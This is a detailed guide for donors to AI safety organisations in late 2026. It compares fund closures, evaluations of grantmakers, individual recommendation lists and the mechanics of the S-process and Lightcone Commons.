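A newly published report can still be out of date. An annual report published in December may describe grants made the previous January by people who have since left. The Transformative AI Fund's first quarterly report is due by the end of 2026, and EA Funds has asked donors to judge the fund by its reports, once they exist, instead of by its launch announcement. Anyone planning to give in the last week of December should look for the report first, though it can cover only a few months of grants, which is too little time for most projects to show results.

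A fund's unspent balance gives a donor some idea of what an extra gift will change. The Long-Term Future Fund had about $3.7 million left when it announced its closure, about as much as it had granted in an average year since 2017. A donation made just before the announcement would have been added to that balance, which was to be divided between the managers' last grants and the new fund.

Some reserve is sensible, since a fund with an empty account can't promise anyone money. The fund's managers also had good reason not to rush to spend what was left, because they might have had to accept weaker projects. Still, a donor should ask how many months of grants the balance would cover and which projects the managers would have supported with more money. If the managers can't name any, the next donation probably isn't urgent.

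Extra money can bring in new applicants. In early 2019, an unexpected donation of about $715,000 led the Long-Term Future Fund to reopen applications for two weeks. The Transformative AI Fund started with far less in reserve. Its seed money of roughly $1 million would pay for about seven grants of $150,000, and EA Funds says the fund could use several times as much.

### When the team leaves

Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund, explained the closure in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Other grantmakers had started making many grants in areas where the fund used to be one of the few sources of money. He and his colleagues also had other work they thought was more valuable, such as Oliver Habryka's Lightcone Commons. Parikh also thinks AI safety needs to notice important ideas that others have missed, and act on them quickly, more than it needs extra hours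 for evaluating applications. Many people, by contrast, say the field needs more grantmakers to handle the money now arriving. He adds that the other managers may not share all his reasons.

The managers could have handed the fund over to Lundin under its old name. Parikh decided against this because he sees the fund's track record as mostly a reflection of particular people's judgment, and a new team would have inherited a reputation, good or bad, that it hadn't earned. His argument also applies to earlier staff changes. The fund had kept its name as managers came and went, so part of its reputation already belonged to people who had left.

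The old managers kept control of about three-quarters of the balance from past donors, or $2.8 million, to spend on existing applicants and through the first round of Lightcone Commons, which waived its fees on the money. The remaining quarter, about $0.9 million, went to the Transformative AI Fund. Parikh argues that this let the new fund make grants and build a record without raising money first. It also helped preserve a well-known place where newcomers without connections could apply at any time.

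This is a reasonable compromise, but it is hard to reconcile with Parikh's reason for retiring the name. If donors were trusting particular people, a quarter of their money went to someone they hadn't chosen. Giving What We Can, however, counts the transfer as a good sign because the old managers could have granted the money themselves. That is some evidence in the new fund's favour, but it is weaker because Parikh also advises the fund and wants this kind of grantmaking to continue.

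Donors who mainly trusted the old managers can follow some of them to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and Lightcone Commons. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* gives 23 October as the approximate date for the first round's recommendations, so a past donor can reasonably ask in December where the money went. Before giving to a different fund, donors should ask who would control its unspent money if the managers resigned.

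### Evaluating the evaluators

Few donors have time to put all these questions to several funds, so Giving What We Can has tried to do it for them. It investigates the organizations that recommend charities or make grants, which it calls evaluators, and decides whether donors should rely on them. It doesn't assess individual charities. Before 2023, it could list a fund because it trusted the organization running it. Since then, its researchers have investigated grantmakers before listing their funds.

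Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* describes how its researchers assess an evaluator. They start with a general list of questions and ask the evaluator for documents. They then pick out the few questions that could change their decision, show them to the evaluator for comment, and keep investigating until they can justify a conclusion. Each evaluation took about ten researcher-days on average, including planning and correspondence.

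In the same year, Giving What We Can decided not to rely on Animal Charity Evaluators' recommendations because that group's process did not sufficiently measure how much good an extra donation would do. Giving What We Can did recommend both the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund.

Giving What We Can's researchers found that the Long-Term Future Fund had strong applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them, and plenty of room for more money. They also found that the fund's managers recorded too little of their reasoning and took too long to answer applicants. The researchers thought both problems arose mainly because the managers struggled to keep up with a surge in applications.

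*Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023) describes how much of the fund's reasoning outside researchers were able to see. They saw nearly the whole internal case for several of the fund's grants and, for the rest, a shorter version written for donors. They also saw some or all of the reasoning behind six of Longview's past grants or investigations, its internal procedures, and its list of expert advisers. They looked beyond the fund because it often paid for projects that another funder would otherwise have supported. In those cases, a donation to the fund mainly freed up money for the other funder's next choice.

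One of the fund's grants was for technical work. Longview had consulted two independent experts, considered what would happen without the money, and made later payments depend on the first year's performance. Townsend found no serious gaps in the argument, but he lacked the expertise to check most of its main premises, so he had to trust Longview and its advisers.

Longview had written down forecasts of what the recipient of an older grant would achieve. The researchers compared these forecasts with public information and found that the recipient had done as well as Longview expected or better. This is the strongest evidence in the evaluation because it concerns results, but it covers only one grant, made several years earlier to a group the researchers already knew.

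Townsend saw only one case in which Longview had studied a project thoroughly and then declined to fund it, which is very little evidence about how well it chooses. He was confident that Longview coordinated with other funders but had not checked detailed examples. Longview's investigations were also uneven. At least one barely discussed how large the grant should be. Longview made forecasts for only some grants and checked them only when considering a renewal.

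Townsend also disclosed a conflict of interest in the evaluation. Giving What We Can had started the Emerging Challenges Fund in 2022 and written its public reports. It gave up that role partway through the evaluation.

The researchers could not say which of the two funds would make better use of another dollar. They thought Longview had the better process, but not necessarily the better grants. Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund therefore gave half its money to each. Part of the case for both was that the researchers knew of no clearly better option, though they had not yet evaluated Founders Pledge's competing fund. A donor who saw "top-rated" on the website might have assumed the comparison was much stricter.

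### Giving What We Can's position in December 2026

These judgments stayed in use for a long time. *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025) reports that Giving What We Can had last evaluated both funds in 2023 and planned to prioritize them in a later round. Both funds announced their closure before that happened.

According to *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), Giving What We Can then approached eight possible evaluators of work on global catastrophic risks, hoping to evaluate several during the year. Only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was available and ready. Giving What We Can aimed to have a result by December, but did not appear to have published one by 4 December 2026. Even a favourable result would not help someone who wants to support AI safety, because that fund is meant to reduce the risk of nuclear war.

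Giving What We Can therefore won't have a recommended AI safety fund this December. Its next evaluations, in early 2027, will include the Transformative AI Fund, but it accepts that all the candidates might fail. In that case, its researchers expect to choose recipients themselves, with advice from experts.

The delay affects anyone who gives to the Risks and Resilience Fund now. Donations that arrived before October 2026 go to the final grant rounds of the two closing funds. Some later donations may go to the nuclear fund, and the rest will wait until the 2027 evaluations are complete. Giving What We Can considers it better to wait than to make a less informed choice sooner. EA Funds argues that new AI safety groups need money before the expected wave of large donations arrives, though it is also trying to raise that money. A donor persuaded by the argument for speed can give to the Transformative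 AI Fund without waiting for a recommendation. Someone who prefers to wait can keep the money until the results are out, unless a tax deadline makes it worth giving this year.

### Private reports and public ones

Longview published an annual report on the Emerging Challenges Fund. It sends reports on its private funds, including the Frontier AI Fund, only to donors. Longview says this lets those funds support projects that are more ambitious, more likely to fail, or confidential.

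Longview's argument has some merit. A group trying to persuade a politician may not want its opponents to read the plan, and a grantmaker can be franker about a founder's weaknesses if the founder won't see the comments. Parikh's reluctance to make grants that might embarrass his host charity also supports the argument.

Public reports can also leave out what donors most need to know. Townsend compared the Emerging Challenges Fund's internal files with its published reports and found that the files nearly always discussed possible harms or the case against a grant, while the published reports did not. He accepted much of the blame on behalf of Giving What We Can, which had written the published reports. The Long-Term Future Fund published less but gave a more balanced picture.

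Few people are in a position to find mistakes in a private report. In the comments on a Longview fundraising post, a reader endorsed the Frontier AI Fund but criticized another private fund, which supports work on digital sentience, because they expected it to pay for unfocused efforts to attract people to the topic. The fund's manager replied that his aims were closer to the reader's than the reader had assumed. The reader then explained that they were criticizing the grants they expected the fund to make, and admitted that they knew of no great opportunities the manager was missing. A public list of grants would have let them discuss what the fund had actually supported.

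A fund can keep a few grants confidential and still be open about the rest. EA Funds says it will leave confidential grants out of the Transformative AI Fund's public database but include them in the overall figures in its reports. Donors should ask for a separate total for confidential grants, since a fund that hides 5% of its spending requires much less trust than one that hides half.

A fund can also let an independent reviewer read its private files and publish an assessment. Longview let Giving What We Can do this in 2023, although it withheld some sensitive details. A donor considering the Frontier AI Fund can ask whether anyone without a stake in it has reviewed its files on similar terms, and what they concluded.

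## Reading published donation recommendations

Every giving season, a few people who follow AI safety closely publish lists of groups they think deserve donations. Their methods have varied widely. One read a year's worth of research papers, another rated grant applications for a large funder, and a third spent an hour or two on each group. A donor should find out how an author worked before deciding how far to trust the list.

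### How the authors worked

The most thorough series of reviews ran on the Effective Altruism Forum from 2016 to 2021. Each year a pseudonymous forum member reviewed the research AI safety organizations had produced and compared it with their budgets, much as a securities analyst compares companies. The 2021 review covers work from December 2020 to November 2021, gives short verdicts on individual papers, and considers how long each group's savings would last. The Centre for the Governance of AI, for example, had about $3.5 million, enough for two or three years, and wasn't actively asking for donations. The Future of Humanity Institute could not share its finances because Oxford University had barred it from fundraising. The reviewer thought this made the institute very difficult to assess.

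Anyone could check these verdicts by reading the same papers. But the method works best for groups that mainly produce research, and is little use for judging a group that mainly talks to legislators. Some academic centres also published too much for one person to cover.

The 2021 review was the last. Its author apologized for cutting corners because of a job, other projects, "the miracle of life" and computer games, which may also explain why the reviews stopped. The review told readers to assume a possible conflict of interest with every group. None of the later posts described here compares output with budget in the same way.

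Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger usually known as Zvi, has rated applications in three rounds as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He struggled to find worthy applicants in 2021, but in 2024 he found more than he could support and published his opinions of them in *The Big Nonprofits Post* (Zvi, 2024). *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Zvi, 2025) combines his findings from two rounds and adds some groups that had not applied. Most of its more than 80 entries give the group's leader, how much money the group could use, and how confident he is in recommending it.

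High confidence means that Zvi knows enough to be sure a group is at least a good choice, even if he doesn't expect it to succeed. For example, he has high confidence in the Topos Institute, which does mathematics related to AI safety, though he expects its work to fail. He recommends it because the possible benefit is large and he sees little chance of harm.

He also warns readers that he was short of time. He worked well beyond the required hours in both rounds and still couldn't seriously investigate every promising application. Groups he didn't already know probably got less attention than they deserved.

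Zvi had planned a third list for 2026 but had no time to write it. Instead, he published a post on 1 December (Zvi, 2026) that opens with a fundraising letter from his own organization, Balsa Research. Balsa campaigns against the Jones Act, a US shipping law, and doesn't work on AI. The second part of the post is the relevant one for AI safety donors. It covers his top picks and Lightcone Commons, the platform for larger donors. The year-old list is still the latest source for his views on most other groups.

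In *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, Michael Dickens (2024) first concluded that research was unlikely to make AI safe in time and that government regulation had a better chance. He wanted to leave the choice of group to an expert grantmaker but found none he agreed with, so he listed every AI policy group he could find and spent one or two hours on each. He stopped reviewing a group once he found a reason not to donate to it, so some of his reviews lack obvious information. He also didn't show drafts to the groups.

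In *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, Dickens (2025) discussed only his leading candidates. He planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US, which organizes protests and letter-writing campaigns and wants governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI. He had already written a much broader report for the research organization Rethink Priorities. *AI Safety Landscape & Strategic Gaps* (Dickens, 2025) reviews 34 areas of work and identifies 77 organizations.

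The staff of Coefficient Giving publish the shortest recommendations. In their 2025 list, published on 19 December, the technical AI safety team suggested only METR (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Staff chose many of the suggestions because they suit individual donors, and present them as reasonably strong options that may not be the best in their field. They also don't expect their brief explanations to persuade anyone who doesn't already trust their judgment. Open Philanthropy (2024), as the organization was then called, included much the same warnings in the previous year's list. No 2026 list appeared to be out by early December, but one could still come out this year if staff keep to last year's timing.

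| Post | Groups covered | Main information used | Time stated | Ranking | Check on funding needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual research reviews, 2016–2021 | Organizations producing AI safety research | Published papers and budgets | No total | No full ranking | Reserves compared with budgets, where groups shared them |
| Zvi, 2024 | Dozens, mostly in AI safety | Grant applications, contacts, his own knowledge | More than the funder required; no total | Three confidence levels | Rough bands |
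| Zvi, 2025 | More than 80 entries, mostly in AI safety | The same, from two rounds | More than the funder required; no total | Three confidence levels and one overall favourite | Rough bands |
| Zvi, 1 December 2026 | Balsa Research and his top picks | Balsa's own letter; his judgment | Too little for a full list | Top picks | Detailed for Balsa |
| Dickens, 19 November 2024 | More than 25 groups, mostly in AI policy | Public materials, some private comments | 1–2 hours per group | Tiers | Asked some groups |
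| Dickens, 22 November 2025 | Leading candidates, with notes on others | Earlier reviews and his own research | None | One favourite | Asked some groups; at least one did not reply |
| Coefficient Giving staff, 19 December 2025 | One in AI safety | Staff knowledge | None | None | Explains the need but gives no amount |

### One group in four posts

METR, which tests how well AI systems can complete complex tasks without human help, appears in four of these posts. A donor who saw only the ratings might think the authors disagreed completely.

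In 2024, Zvi wrote that METR's need for funding was "None Whatsoever" because it had just received a large amount. A year later, METR was raising money again, and Zvi thought it could use more than $2 million. He admired its work in both years and only its finances had changed, so a donor who relied on the 2024 post in 2025 would have ruled out a group that needed money. Even in 2024, another forum post said that METR had enough for the short term but that its computing budget was growing very fast.

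Coefficient Giving's staff also thought METR could use more money in 2025. METR competes for employees with AI companies but takes no funding from them, to avoid conflicts of interest. Its founder, Beth Barnes, described hiring as the main limit on its research. The staff don't explain why METR isn't a Coefficient Giving grantee, and a donor could reasonably ask.

Dickens was much less enthusiastic. In 2024 he put METR among the groups he might fund if he had a lot more money, just above those he would not fund at all. METR's recent funding probably wasn't the main reason, because he had a separate category for good groups that didn't need money and didn't put METR in it.

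Dickens's assumptions probably explain more. METR has helped AI companies write safety policies, in which they promise certain precautions as their systems become more dangerous. The Coefficient Giving staff count this as one of the biggest successes in governing advanced AI. Nine major companies have adopted such policies, and METR has received public credit for helping with five. Dickens thinks a pause in AI development would be better than these policies and doubts that companies will voluntarily adopt good ones, so he could accept every fact in the staff's account and still think METR had achieved little.

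A donor can check how many companies have safety policies and ask METR how much money it needs. It is much harder to determine whether voluntary policies make a catastrophe less likely, and the donor's answer to that question matters more than any of the four ratings. Another forum commenter doubted METR's value because AI companies already test their own systems and might use METR's tests to find out which changes make those systems more capable. A donor could investigate this concern by asking what METR has found that the companies missed.

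### Disagreements about money and evidence

Recommenders sometimes seem to disagree about a charity's quality when they are counting its funding differently. The Center for AI Safety does research and campaigns for regulation. In 2024, Zvi thought it would be "pretty crazy" not to give the Center the funding it needed. Dickens also thought well of it but considered it well funded, because it had received $9 million from Open Philanthropy and nearly $1 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A third post from that period reported that Open Philanthropy was not then funding the Center and that the Center could use more money.

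These accounts are consistent, because an organization can receive $9 million over several years, spend it, and then lose its main funder. Past grants show who once trusted a group, but to judge its room for more funding, a donor needs to know its current reserves and next year's budget.

Zvi and Dickens also looked at different evidence about the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Zvi asked a trusted contact with experience in the UK government, who liked the group and pointed to useful things it had done. Dickens skimmed several of its reports because they were easier to judge than its conversations with officials. He reviewed two in detail, was 75% confident that they were not good, and would not fund the group. One of the reports proposed that AI companies use outside auditors but gave the auditors no real power.

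If the think tank does its best work in private meetings, its reports are a poor guide to its value. But a contact's approval is also weak evidence that the think tank changed policy, and Zvi admits it is hard to know how much credit any one group deserves for the UK's growing attention to the most advanced AI. A donor could ask the think tank to name one decision it influenced and an official who could confirm it.

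Zvi lowered his confidence in the group from medium to low in 2025. He thought its proposals might be too moderate, and he worried about its size, the change of government and how much influence the UK had elsewhere. Only some of these concerns are about the group's own performance. A donor who thinks moderate proposals are more likely to become law might count their moderation in the group's favour.

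### Finding the author's assumptions

Dickens puts probabilities on many of his assumptions, which makes them easy to find. He is 80% confident that policy work is more promising than technical research, and 80% confident that opposing AI companies is better than cooperating with them. He is also 80% confident that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) has poor judgment about AI policy, so he generally avoids groups it has funded. A donor who trusts its judgment would count the same grants in a group's favour.

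He also built a rough model to compare research with policy. A donation to research matters most if the world ends up spending close to the amount needed to make AI safe, just as a single vote matters most in a close election. His middle guesses were that the problem would cost $100 billion to solve and that the world would spend $1 billion. He was very unsure of both figures, so there was still some chance they would turn out to be close to each other.

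In his model, which used inputs he described as made up, policy work was about three times as cost-effective as research. With somewhat more pessimistic inputs, it was over a thousand times as cost-effective. Research was more cost-effective if researchers had close to an even chance of solving the problem without government help. He had already chosen policy before he built the model, and said that if the result had contradicted that choice, he would first have tried to change the model. The ratio of three is therefore not independent support for his choice. The model is more useful for finding the assumption that would reverse his conclusion, and a donor who is optimistic about research has good reason to look for recommendations elsewhere.

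Zvi uses fewer numbers but is open about his preferences. He favours groups that influence governments and AI companies, along with unconventional technical research. He gives less priority to training programmes because there are already many good groups that need money. For example, he says MATS, which trains new AI safety researchers, is very good at what it does, but he has only medium confidence in it as a place to donate. His praise is more relevant than his rating to a donor who thinks the field lacks skilled researchers.

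Zvi and Dickens disagree less about PauseAI than their choices suggest. In 2024, Zvi did not think an outright pause at that point was close to the best policy, but he wrote that people who did should be excited to fund the group. Dickens believes a pause is the least bad plan available, and PauseAI US became his favourite. A donor has to decide whether a pause is a good idea before copying either of them.

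### Checking the date

Funding needs go out of date faster than opinions about the quality of a group's work. In 2024, Zvi thought the AI Futures Project, which makes forecasts about AI, could use between $250,000 and $2 million. A year later, Zvi still had high confidence in it but wrote that it needed no money for now. The 2025 list also includes the Long-Term Future Fund as having room for more than $2 million, but that fund is now closing.

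Recommendations can also go out of date when a group's leader or policies change. SaferAI, which works on European AI rules, lost its leader after the 2025 funding round, and Zvi advised donors to reassess it before giving a substantial amount. ControlAI, which campaigns for an international ban on superintelligent AI, was Dickens's tentative favourite among groups that can't receive tax-deductible gifts. A poster in a later forum discussion reported that ControlAI was accepting only gifts of $100,000 or more, so most readers could no longer follow the recommendation.

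Sometimes a group disappears from the lists without explanation. The Center for AI Policy, which drafted a model law on AI safety, was a top candidate for Dickens, and Zvi had high confidence in it in 2024. Neither writer's 2025 list mentions it. Donors who find such a group in an old post should check that it still exists and wants donations before sending money.

### Separating knowledge from hearsay

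Long lists mix groups the author knows well with groups that someone else praised. Zvi had taken part several times in the AI Futures Project's scenario exercise and had watched Palisade Research demonstrate dangerous AI capabilities to other people. He included AI Safety Cape Town because of a strong endorsement from one person whose opinion he values. He liked the idea behind SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, but had not had time to confirm that the group carried it out well. The first two entries therefore give a donor better grounds to act than the other two.

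Readers can't check some of the first-hand knowledge behind recommendations. Zvi says he confirmed from confidential information that the Effective Institutions Project had helped improve safety practices at a major AI company. He may well be right, but a donor has to take his word for it. If a second author recommends the same group, a donor can ask whether that author saw separate evidence or only heard about it from the same people.

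### Looking for the missing groups

Zvi leaves a group off his list if he considers it a poor use of extra money, if he thinks his honest opinion would hurt it, or if it asked him not to include it. He may also not know about some groups. PauseAI was on his 2024 list but not his 2025 one, and readers can't tell which of these reasons applies, if any.

Dickens's recommendations are more informative because he also names groups he would not fund. But his 2024 review mostly covered policy groups, so a research group's absence from it means little. Absence from Coefficient Giving's staff list also means little, because the list had only one AI safety suggestion. A donor can ask an author about a particular group, though a busy author may not reply, and Zvi says he generally can't consider additional organizations.

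### Reading the comments and the corrections

A commenter on Zvi's 2025 post spotted a problem with his funding labels. "Low" means that a group could probably cover its needs with less than $250,000, but a reader skimming the list could take it to mean the need isn't urgent. A tiny group that will close next month unless it raises $50,000 would have the "Low" label. Such groups are worth a close look for donors with modest sums, because a few thousand dollars can cover a meaningful share of a tiny group's needs.

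Dickens also corrected his 2025 post after a reader explained how the Survival and Flourishing Fund matched donations. The fund had offered to match up to $1.3 million in gifts to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and $900,000 to Palisade. The size of a match reflected what a group thought would help its fundraising, not how highly the fund rated the group. Someone who read the post in its first week might have taken a larger match for a stronger endorsement. Dickens keeps a short record of such changes at the end of the post.

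Readers can catch other mistakes by comparing a rating with its explanation. Zvi gives the Existential Risk Observatory a medium confidence rating, but writes in the explanation that he had lowered it to low. Similar names also cause confusion. In his entry on the Center for AI Safety, Dickens calls its lobbying arm the Center for AI Policy Action Fund, but the Center for AI Policy is a different organization. Zvi lists each group's leader partly so that donors can confirm they have found the right one.

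### Lists that groups write themselves

In some roundups, the groups write their own entries. Examples include a November 2026 list of grassroots AI safety groups and the Effective Altruism Forum's Marginal Funding Week, when organizations explain what they would do with more money. These entries can be more current than an outsider's review, and the roundups often include groups that no well-known author has covered. But the groups are appealing for money, so they won't explain why donors should give elsewhere.

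A good appeal includes promises that donors can check later. In *AMA PauseAI US needs money ask founder exec dir Holly Elmore*, Elmore took questions from forum members about the group she runs. She planned to expand its lobbying and, by the second quarter, to have better legal compliance and a website that would help it hold larger and more frequent protests. In November 2025, Dickens reported that PauseAI US had a full-time lobbyist with some early successes, though he found it hard to judge how important they were. He had seen no big visible effects from the protests. Dickens is also a donor, but an outsider's account like his is still a useful supplement to the group's own.

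The format of the Balsa letter that Zvi published in 2026 would help AI safety donors, though the letter has little to do with AI. Balsa says that $250,000 would keep it running much as it is and pay for an editor, while $650,000 would let it grow as fast as it thinks realistic. It gives a cost for each person it wants to hire. It also admits spending around $60,000 on two teams of academics who have not yet produced meaningful results. A donor can ask any group what different amounts would buy, what each part costs, and what went wrong last year.

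### How much money the posts move

Recommendation posts influence some donors. The clearest large example is the reader who reported in a comment that they sold an extra $200,000 in OpenAI shares after the 2024 post about gaps in AI safety funding. The comment doesn't show how much the reader went on to donate, or whether any of it reached the groups in the post.

Another reader thanked Dickens for inspiring a large part of almost $30,000 in donations over a year. About 70% of the total, roughly $21,000, went to AI policy groups, mainly Palisade. The reader wasn't sure where the money would have gone without his posts. In Coefficient Giving's (2025) collection of staff members' personal donations, one programme officer wrote that posts from Marginal Funding Week had helped her choose two new charities, both in global health.

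The only broader figure comes from the Effective Altruism Forum's team, which says that organizations raised between $130,000 and $150,000 by posting during the 2024 giving season. That total covers every cause on the forum, and it is less than the one reader's extra share sale. The team runs the event and wants more groups to take part.

This evidence is weak. People who changed their donations are more likely to comment than those who read a post and did nothing, and even they may not know what they would have done otherwise. The comments also don't show that the money did more good where it ended up. Still, $21,000 is a lot for a group that needs less than $250,000, and several readers may act on the same recommendation within a few weeks. A donor who finds a small group through a popular post should ask how much it has raised since the post came out.

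## Platforms that combine the judgments of several evaluators

Donors who read several recommendation lists have to decide for themselves how to combine the opinions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons use software for this. Several people rate the same applications, and the software turns their ratings into tens of millions of dollars in grants. Small donors can't take part in either, but they can read some of the results. They can also use three public projects, Manifund, grantmaking.ai and the GiveWiki, which collect opinions less formally.

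### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls its allocation method the S-process, short for simulation process. Each applicant is automatically considered for a speculation grant, an early payment that one of the fund's trusted "speculators" can approve on their own judgment. In practice, an application usually needs this grant to be evaluated by the fund's recommenders. The fund says that more than 95% of the applications they evaluated in past rounds had received one. Recommenders can add other applications themselves but rarely do.

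The recommenders then estimate how much good each further dollar would do at each group. The value usually falls as the grant grows, since the first $50,000 might keep a small group running, while the tenth $50,000 might pay for a hire it could manage without. Recommenders discuss their ratings and revise them during the round. The funder rates the recommenders similarly, by deciding how much he values the first dollar allocated on each person's advice and how quickly that value falls with further dollars.

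As the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explains, an algorithm then goes round the recommenders in turn, each time putting some money where that person's ratings are highest. Suppose, for illustration, that two recommenders, Ana and Ben, rate a research group and a policy group as follows:

| Use of the money | Ana's rating per dollar | Ben's rating per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Research group, first $50,000 | 10 | 7 |
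| Research group, second $50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| Policy group, first $50,000 | 4 | 6 |

If the funder lets Ana and Ben each direct $50,000, both start by giving $25,000 to the research group, which covers its first $50,000. Their ratings then diverge, so Ana gives her remaining $25,000 to the research group and Ben gives his to the policy group. The research group ends up with $75,000 and the policy group with $25,000. If the funder had trusted only Ana with the $100,000, the research group would have received all of it, while Ben alone would have given each group $50,000.

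The funder can simulate many such splits before choosing one, which is where the name comes from. In 2025 he could also adjust the final amounts himself.

### Disagreement in the 2025 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) covers a round in which twelve recommenders advised one funder, Jaan Tallinn, on $34.33 million in grants. Six worked on the Main Track, three on the Freedom Track, and three on the Fairness Track. The Freedom recommenders looked for ways to stop AI from concentrating authority, and the Fairness recommenders looked for ways to use AI to help people with little power. Recommenders on any track could rate any eligible application.

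The fund also created an artificial thirteenth recommender by averaging everyone's ratings with equal weight. The results for five groups, in thousands of dollars, were these:

| Group | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Average of all recommenders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 46 | 1,561 | 0 | 0 | 1,607 |
| SecureDNA | 1,423 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 1,500 |
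| FAR.AI | 63 | 10 | 170 | 676 | 919 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | 0 | 7 | 318 | 431 | 756 |
| METR | 192 | 265 | 15 | 76 | 548 |

MIRI, one of the oldest AI safety organizations, received a $1.6 million recommendation, 97% of it from the Freedom Track rather than the Main Track. The average of all the recommenders added nothing, and one enthusiastic person on the Freedom Track may account for most of the money, so the total doesn't show wide agreement. By contrast, nearly three-quarters of FAR.AI's money came from the average, which suggests that many recommenders liked it moderately.

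The fund warns readers about this. It designed the S-process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about, because requiring general agreement would exclude most unusual ideas. Recommenders can also publicly disown a grant. At least two did so for Ovelle Bio, a company that still received a $667,000 recommendation.

The low figures are harder to interpret than the high ones. Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, who lead MIRI, were two of the six Main Track recommenders. If they stayed out of decisions about their own organization, the Main Track's $46,000 reflects the views of at most four people. The Fairness Track had only $1.8 million to direct, so its recommenders may have liked MIRI but used up the money on groups they liked more. Even the average's zero is ambiguous, because its ratings would have fallen as the Freedom Track's money arrived.

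The totals also depend heavily on whom Tallinn trusts. The fund had expected the Freedom Track to direct between $2 million and $4 million, but it directed $13.99 million, most likely because Tallinn chose to rely on those recommenders much more than planned. A different funder with the same twelve sets of ratings might have given MIRI a fraction of the amount.

Early and late judgments can differ too. Speculators had already awarded the Center for AI Safety about $434,000 when the recommenders settled on $289,000, a third less. The fund lets a group keep the larger sum, so a donor who looks only at how much the Center received would miss the recommenders' lower figure.

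### Matching pledges

About 28% of the money in the 2025 round came as matching pledges, in which the funder promises to add money for every dollar a group raises elsewhere, up to a limit. Each group chose its own deadline and rate, between 25 cents and $4 per outside dollar. Apart from its speculation grants, MIRI's entire recommendation was a matching pledge of up to $1,392,000. To collect the full amount, MIRI had to raise the same sum from other people by the end of 2025.

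The rates greatly affect how much an organization must raise to collect its full pledge. The Flourishing Future Foundation had a pledge of $270,000 at $3 per dollar raised, so it needed to raise $90,000. The Centre for the Governance of AI had a pledge of $696,000 at 25 cents per dollar raised, so it needed almost $2.8 million.

On paper, a $1,000 gift would have brought the first group another $3,000 and the second another $250. But a gift brought extra matching money only if the group would otherwise have fallen short of its limit. In a comment on the Lightcone Commons launch post, someone who had gone through one of the fund's rounds with a pledge wrote that much of this matching has no real counterfactual effect. Money that Tallinn doesn't pay out is presumably still available for his other grants, so a successful match may partly move money from one good group to another.

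Pledges can also inflate a group's total, because the algorithm gave a boost to groups that accepted them, on the theory that the outside money counts as part of the benefit. The size of a recommendation therefore depends both on what the recommenders thought of a group and on whether the group accepted a pledge.

The last deadline in the 2025 announcement passed on 30 September 2026. The fund continued the programme in 2026, so a group may have a new pledge this December. A donor should ask how much of the pledge is unclaimed, when it expires, and whether the group expects to reach the limit without help.

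### What outsiders can learn from the fund

The fund's announcement lists grant amounts but not the reasons for them, and it gives the purpose of most grants only as "General support". Recommenders may publish their own ratings and notes as long as they protect anonymous colleagues and applicants' privacy. Zvi Mowshowitz's lists of nonprofits began this way. The best way for a small donor to find out why a group did well is usually to read what a named recommender has written.

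Recommenders have little time for each application. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi reports that the 2026 round had more than 200 applications after the first filter, while the fund asks recommenders for about 30 hours of work. That comes to about nine minutes per application, without setting aside any time for meetings. Zvi already knew many of the applicants and had better software than in earlier years, but he still thought the process was breaking down under the number of applications. A small or zero figure for a charity may therefore mean that nobody looked at it closely.

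The results also go out of date. Applications for the main 2026 round closed on 22 April, and the fund planned to announce its recommendations in September, so a donor who acts on them in December is relying on budgets that the groups wrote at least seven months earlier.

### How Lightcone Commons differs

Oliver Habryka's team built Lightcone Commons, drawing partly on its work on software for the S-process. Each recommender, called an evaluator, writes a funding order, which is a ranked plan for spending any amount of money. An evaluator might fund one project until the next dollar would do as much good at a second, then fund both until a third becomes equally attractive, and so on. Funders write orders too, but theirs can rank evaluators as well as projects.

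When several funders want the same project, they share its cost in proportion to their total giving in the round. Suppose one funder is giving $300,000, another is giving $100,000, and both want to pay for a $40,000 project. The first pays $30,000 and the second pays $10,000. If they chose the project by following evaluators, they also pay 5% in fees, which adds $1,500 for the first and $500 for the second.

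Now suppose the smaller funder thinks the project deserves only $20,000. The two split the first $20,000 in the same ratio, $15,000 and $5,000, and the larger funder pays the rest, which raises its share to $35,000.

This gives the smaller funder a reason to leave the project off the list, since the larger one would then pay the full $40,000 and the smaller one could spend its $10,000 on something else. Zvi concedes that people can game the rule to some extent, but thinks the other participants would notice. That is plausible for a few dozen people who know each other, but less so if the platform grows as Habryka hopes.

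The platform also tries to save evaluators time. They can ignore applications outside their field, as Zvi planned to do. *Lightcone Commons* estimates that a new evaluator needs at least 40 to 50 hours to get started and 20 to 30 more each round. Because Habryka was seeking thousands of applications, his staff read each one first and give it star ratings from one to five. A commenter asked whether the staff's tastes would influence which applications get funded. The question is fair, because an evaluator with 40 hours will be tempted to start with the five-star applications.

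Applicants don't need a speculation grant to enter, and they get no boost for matching pledges. Evaluators have no veto, so one who thinks a project is harmful can argue against it but can't stop another funder from paying for it.

Rounds run every three months, whereas an S-process round takes six to eight. Habryka hopes to make them monthly, perhaps in early 2027. For projects that can't wait, a funder can give an invited grantor a budget to spend immediately. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round also chooses that project, the first $10,000 goes back into the grantor's budget, so a grantor with good judgment can use the same money repeatedly.

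### The first round's results

Lightcone Commons had settled its first round of grants by mid-November 2026. The platform's public home page, *The commons without the tragedy*, links to a report on what the round funded, so a donor can look up a group in the report without joining.

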